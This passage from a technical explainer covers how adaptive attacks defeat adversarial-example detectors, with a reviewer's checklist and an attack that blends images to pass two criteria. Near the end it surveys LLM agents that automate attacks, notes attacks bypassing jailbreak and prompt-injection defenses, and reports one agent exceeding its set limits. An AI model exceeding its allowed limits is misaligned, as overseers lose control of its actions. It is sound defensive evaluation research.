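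False alarms probably account for much of the reported 19.3-point gain. Accuracy on benign CIFAR-10 images fell by about 21 points, as it would if the test wrongly flagged about 23% of the images that the classifier got right. Without the defense, the classifier got about half of the altered images wrong on average. A detector that flagged 23% of images at random would have stopped enough of these attacks to gain about 12 points, more than half of the reported gain.

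On Fashion-MNIST, the same calculation gives a gain of about 16 points for random flagging, but the actual gain was 2.3, so the test seems to have flagged altered clothing images less often than benign ones. The attackers also did not try to match logits on their substitute networks, so the CIFAR-10 figures do not measure how well the test would work against a black-box attacker who tailors the objective to it.

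### Adversarially trained classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues expected logit matching to work poorly if the defender added the noise test to an adversarially trained classifier. Engstrom and colleagues had found in 2019 that such classifiers make it hard to give an altered image the same logits as an image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues left readers to work out how well the test detects attacks on a robust classifier, and whether an attacker could do better by putting s2 directly into the objective.

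*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain the difficulty. It compared an image's distance to the nearest decision boundary with the predicted class's logit margin over the runner-up, using adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The two were strongly correlated in all but two of the networks plotted, with rank correlations up to 0.86.

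An adversarial image altered by at most 8/255 must have a decision boundary within 8/255 of it, because the classifier labels the original correctly. If the logit margin tracks the distance to the boundary, the adversarial image must have a small margin, so the attacker cannot make it imitate a benign image that the classifier is sure about.

But the attacker could instead imitate a benign image with a small margin, and many benign images have one. Wu and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network that classified 84.9% of benign CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 53.1% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. So roughly a third of the unaltered test images lie within 8/255 of a decision boundary. A detector strict enough to flag every small margin would flag these images too. Ngnawé and colleagues measured the correlation on ordinary test images, so it may be weaker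 on images that an attacker has optimized.

Adversarial training might also weaken the signal that the noise test relies on. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that adversarially trained networks have lower maximum logits and smaller gaps between logits on average than ordinary networks. That may make PGD less likely to produce an abnormal s2.

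None of these studies ran the noise test on an adversarially trained classifier. The nearest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who added random noise of up to 8/255 to adversarial images and checked whether the predicted labels changed. On the network just mentioned, noise raised accuracy on FAB images from 53.6% to 69.3%, but on PGD images only from 55.8% to 56.0%. These results don't establish how well the noise test would do, because the test measures margins and can detect an attack even when the label stays the same. On ordinary networks, noise corrected none of the PGD images in Wu and colleagues' experiment, yet Roth and colleagues had detected nearly all of their PGD images with the noise test.

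Wu and colleagues later built a defense for adversarially trained classifiers. Instead of only adding random noise, it starts from a random perturbation and then changes the input to raise the loss of all classes at once. They expected this to disturb wrong predictions more than right ones, because adversarial training makes the network's output for the true class more stable. On the strongest network they tested, the defense raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.2% to 72.7%.

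That defense also failed against an adaptive attack. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) attacked a classifier protected by it, using EOT to handle the randomness, and measured 61.0% accuracy. Without the added defense, the same adversarially trained classifier scored 63.0% and ran about 46 times as fast.

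## Judging whether a detector has been properly tested

Roth and colleagues' defense-aware attack had the wrong objective, and nobody could have seen this from the table of detection rates alone. A reviewer of a new detector therefore has to work out from the detector's rule how an attack on it should work. Most of the checks below come from Tramèr and colleagues, who recorded how they found each of their attacks, including their failed attempts.

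### The checks, in order

1. Write down what an input must satisfy to pass. For the noise test, the classifier must give a wrong label and the noise statistic must stay below its threshold for every class. Read the code as well as the paper, because the two can differ. It is a bad sign if the paper never states the condition, or if its attacks address only the wrong label.

2. Confirm that the attack's loss measures exactly that condition. To check that a loss is consistent, imagine an optimizer that always finds its best possible value, and ask whether the resulting image would have to pass. A 2020 defense by Yin and colleagues shows how a reasonable-looking loss can fail. It trains one detector per class, and in one version the predicted class is the one whose detector gives the highest score. Yin and colleagues attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. But an attacker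 can do that by raising every score equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and raised its score above the rest. At 5% false positives, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

3. Compare the statistic's distribution on benign and attacked inputs. Plot each component separately too. If the attack works as intended, the two distributions overlap. If the attacked images lie far outside the benign range, as PGD's logit margins do, the detector may only be catching an excess that the attacker doesn't need.

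4. Try matching a benign input's logits or features (the outputs of an inner layer). If everything the detector reads is nearly the same as for a benign image, the detector has to accept the altered image too. This makes matching a good early attempt even when the detector's formula is complicated. Be suspicious if a detector reads only a few numbers and its evaluation leaves this attack out.

5. Average over the detector's randomness, using the right objective. ME-Net, another of the thirteen defenses, randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its original evaluation restarted the attack several times but did not average the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced that attack, which left 35% accuracy, and then averaged each gradient over 40 random deletions, which left 15%. Averaging helps only if the loss is consistent, as the noise test showed.

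6. Keep the attack simple. When an attack with many parts fails, it is hard to tell whether the detector resisted it or the optimizer got stuck. One warning sign is a result that changes sharply with the learning rate. Once a simple attack works, give it more steps and restarts. Against Yin and colleagues' defense, 200 steps and ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, which suggested that little was left to gain.

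7. Report more than detection rates. The paper should give the false positive rate, the classifier's accuracy and the attack's success rate at the same threshold. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, asks for a combined figure, the robust accuracy with detection. An image counts towards it only if the system labels the original correctly and then rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the limit. This share is at least 100% minus the false positive rate, the rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate. A lone AUC, which averages performance over all thresholds, is not enough to calculate it.

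### A detector with two opposing criteria

In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) presented a close relative of the noise test. Their detector applies two criteria:

- **Noise check.** Add Gaussian noise and measure how much the class probabilities change. Reject the image if they change a lot.
- **Step count.** Run a gradient attack on the incoming image and count the steps until its label changes. Reject the image if this takes many steps.

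The step count relies on the fact that a gradient attack can find a decision boundary very close to an ordinary image, even though random noise rarely changes the image's label. An attacker who makes an image stable under noise tends to push it deep into the wrong class, which raises the step count. In an experiment on ImageNet, altered images began to fail the step count at almost the same point in the attack as they began to pass the noise check. Yu and colleagues concluded that the criteria were "mutually exclusive" for an attacker.

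They tested this with an attack that minimizes

λ·L_label + L_noise + L_toward + L_away.

L_label measures how far the classifier is from giving the chosen wrong label. Its target is the original image's probabilities with the true and wrong classes swapped, which avoids the excessive confidence that ordinary PGD produces. L_noise is the average change in the probabilities under noise. L_toward is low if one gradient step towards another class is enough to make the classifier give that class's label. L_away is low if one step away from the wrong class is enough to make the classifier stop giving the wrong label.

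The attacker could change each pixel value by up to a tenth of its range, which often left visible distortion. Even so, the detector caught at least 49% of the altered ImageNet images at a 20% false positive rate. Under the same conditions, feature squeezing caught almost none.

The four-term loss was hard to optimize for several reasons. L_noise pushes the image away from the boundary, while L_toward and L_away pull it back. Only L_label has an adjustable weight, and Yu and colleagues set that weight high enough for L_label to dominate the other terms, so that the attack would almost always fool the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the other terms then had little effect on the final image. L_toward and L_away also contain a gradient step, so Yu and colleagues had to approximate their gradients.

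The published results already gave reason to doubt the test. With the cross-entropy loss and a learning rate of 0.01, the noise check caught 58.5% of altered ImageNet images and the step count towards a chosen class caught 20.5%. At a learning rate of 0.1, they caught 6.6% and 72.4%. Yu and colleagues read this as a trade-off that every attacker faces, but one would also expect it from an optimizer that overshoots in one direction or the other and misses the images in between.

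Tramèr and colleagues found another problem in the code. The attack used the raw gradient, whereas standard PGD uses only its sign. The raw gradient can be 100,000 times smaller when the classifier is confident. The detector used the same kind of update to count its steps, so its count partly measured the size of the gradient instead of the distance to the boundary. They thought the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD.

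### The binary search

Tramèr and colleagues dropped the four-term loss and looked for a suitable image between the original x and a confident adversarial example x':

1. Run 100 steps of standard PGD to produce x'.
2. Blend the two images: x_α = α·x' + (1 − α)·x. Every blend stays within the limit on the change, because each pixel value lies between its values in x and x'.
3. Test the blend halfway along. If it passes the noise check but has too high a step count, it is too deep inside the wrong class, so move towards x. If it fails the noise check but passes the step count, it is too close to the boundary, so move towards x'.
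4. Keep halving the interval until a blend passes both. If a blend fails both, make a new x' and start again.

This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the altered images on either dataset. The ImageNet result matters more because Yu and colleagues had warned that CIFAR-10 violates the detector's assumptions. Images that satisfy both criteria could therefore be found, and the apparent conflict between the criteria came from how the earlier attack searched for them.

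### The thirteen defenses

The noise test and Yu and colleagues' detector were two of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented. All had appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. Tramèr and colleagues selected them to cover different ideas, so the defenses are not a random sample, but the researchers chose them before knowing the outcomes and reported every case. The developers of twelve of the defenses confirmed that the evaluations were accurate. The attacks always reduced accuracy well below the original claim, though not always to zero.

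Nearly all of the thirteen defenses had faced an adaptive attack in their original evaluations, so ignorance of such attacks does not explain their failures. By comparison, about a third of the defenses in the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients had faced one, and almost none of those that Carlini and Wagner examined in 2017. The attacks that broke the thirteen needed no new techniques. The defense papers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues list an inconsistent loss among the lessons of five of the thirteen cases.

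Tramèr and colleagues warn against using their own attacks as templates. For any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust, so withstanding a fixed attack such as logit matching proves little. They recommend that the main evaluation consist only of attacks designed for the defense, with standard attacks in an appendix. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defenses that they broke completely, and it cannot be applied directly to many detectors.

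### What a detection claim implies about classification

Tramèr proved that robust detection and robust classification differ less in difficulty than researchers had assumed. Suppose a detector is robust to changes of size ε. Anyone could then build a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2, as follows:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it accepts the image, output the label.
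2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and output that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the unaltered original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. A robust detector accepts no wrongly labelled image within that distance, so the label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

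The argument also works in reverse. A classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. However, this detector also rejects ordinary images that lie too close to a decision boundary.

Reviewers can check whether a detector's claimed robust accuracy is plausible by comparing it with the best robust accuracy of classifiers against changes half as large. A claim at 8/255 should not greatly exceed the best classifier result at 4/255. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. For example, a 2019 detector claimed at least 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes with an L2 size of 2.9, but the best classifier reached 30% at half that size.

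The theorem is exact, but the plausibility check also assumes that unlimited computation at test time would not by itself make classifiers much more robust. Without this assumption, a claim that beats the record would not be suspicious, because the implied classifier has to search every nearby image, which is infeasible with a neural network. Tramèr gives reasons to believe the assumption but acknowledges that the question is open. The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which excludes the usual way of measuring adversarial patches (visible stickers that cover part of an image).

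The check can expose an extravagant claim, but passing it is not evidence for a modest one. Tramèr calculated that Roth and colleagues' results implied robust accuracy of at least 66% at 8/255. The best classifier reached 79% at 4/255, so their noise test passed the check. Yu and colleagues' detector implied at least 7% on ImageNet, only slightly more than the best classifier's 5%. Yet attackers reduced the detection rates of both to zero.

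### Applying the checks to a 2025 detector

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. One part uses small networks trained on benign images to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the last layer's output. It treats large errors concentrated in a few layers as suspicious. The other part slightly transforms the image and compares the change in the prediction with the change in the inner layers. The detector standardizes both scores against benign images, squares them and adds them. Because of the squaring, it also flags images that look unusually consistent.

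On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 99.99% against AutoAttack and 95.95% against Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The adaptive tests gave very different results. In the table, robust accuracy is the share of images classified correctly before the attack for which the attacker failed to change the label or failed to evade the detector. The perturbation limit is 8/255 and the nominal false positive rate is 5%.

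| Attack | Classifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal-PGD | Ordinary | 33.7% |
| PGD on classifier and detector together | Ordinary | 20.7–23.4% |
| SimBA, 1,000 queries to the classifier | Ordinary | 97.6% |
| PGD on classifier and detector together | Adversarially trained | 93.3–93.6% |

Orthogonal-PGD is a version of PGD designed to keep progress against the classifier from undoing progress against the detector, and vice versa. SimBA changes the image by trial and error, without using gradients.

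Yun and colleagues report their results well. They count an attack as successful only if it fools both parts of the system, and they measured a false positive rate of 5.58% on separate data. They also acknowledge that their own attack severely weakens the detector when used alone, and that stronger attacks remain to be tried.

The attack's objective deserves more scrutiny. It adds λ times the detector's score to a misclassification loss, without accounting for whether an image already passes the detector. Yun and colleagues tried λ at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the attack was strongest at 1. At a 25% false positive rate, robust accuracy fell from 54.3% with λ at 0.25 to 44.5% with λ at 1, and a larger λ might lower it further.

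They also found that the gradients for fooling the classifier and for satisfying the reconstruction test pointed in opposing directions on 99.8% of the images they examined. This conflict is local, and they measured it on images that PGD had already made. Yu and colleagues saw a similar conflict before the binary search found images that met both of their criteria.

The adaptive tests did not include feature matching, although it is an obvious attack to try on a detector that reads the network's layers. The SimBA result adds little evidence that the detector is robust, because the attack queried only the classifier and was not designed to evade the detector.

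The figure of about 93% for the adversarially trained classifier most needs testing with an independent attack. Tramèr's check would not rule it out. After allowing for false alarms and the classifier's own errors, the figure would exceed the 79% record from 2021 only if the classifier labelled at least about 90% of ordinary images correctly. The adversarially trained networks described earlier labelled 85% to 87% correctly.

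### Automating the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave the task of writing such attacks to agents built on large language models. Each agent received a defense's code and 1,000 images, which its attack could alter only within a fixed limit. An attack succeeded if it cut the defense's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

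In the March 2025 preprint, the best agent broke 11 of 51 real implementations. A different agent broke 18 of 24 cleaner versions written for a course. Much of the difficulty came from the code. The best agent got only 31 of the 51 real defenses running in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22.

The benchmark includes Yu and colleagues' detector but not the noise test. The best result against that detector lowered accuracy from 49.1% to 36.4%, which did not count as a break, although the binary search had been public since 2020. Giving agents the published attack papers did not significantly raise their success rate.

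Scores rose within months. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and that a group of agents together broke 37%. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

Some defenses protect language models against prompts that bypass their safety training or against malicious instructions hidden in their input. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass such defenses too.

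*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that develop attack algorithms against language models. Their attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining and tuning those methods, and the paper reports no fundamentally new algorithm. It argues that every new defense should at least withstand automated attack research. But the agents were given a fixed loss and searched for better ways to minimize it. Against the noise test, PGD minimized its loss well enough, and the hard part was recognizing that this loss was wrong.

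The 2020 claim still holds for fixed sets of attacks such as AutoAttack. It no longer holds for agents that can read a defense's code and write an attack for it, since they have broken some real defenses. Their successes are easy to verify by running the altered images through the detector and measuring the changes. This check is needed because one agent in *Claudini* began to exceed its set limits once it ran out of real improvements. An agent's failure is much weaker evidence than a success, because the agent may just have been unable to get the code to run.
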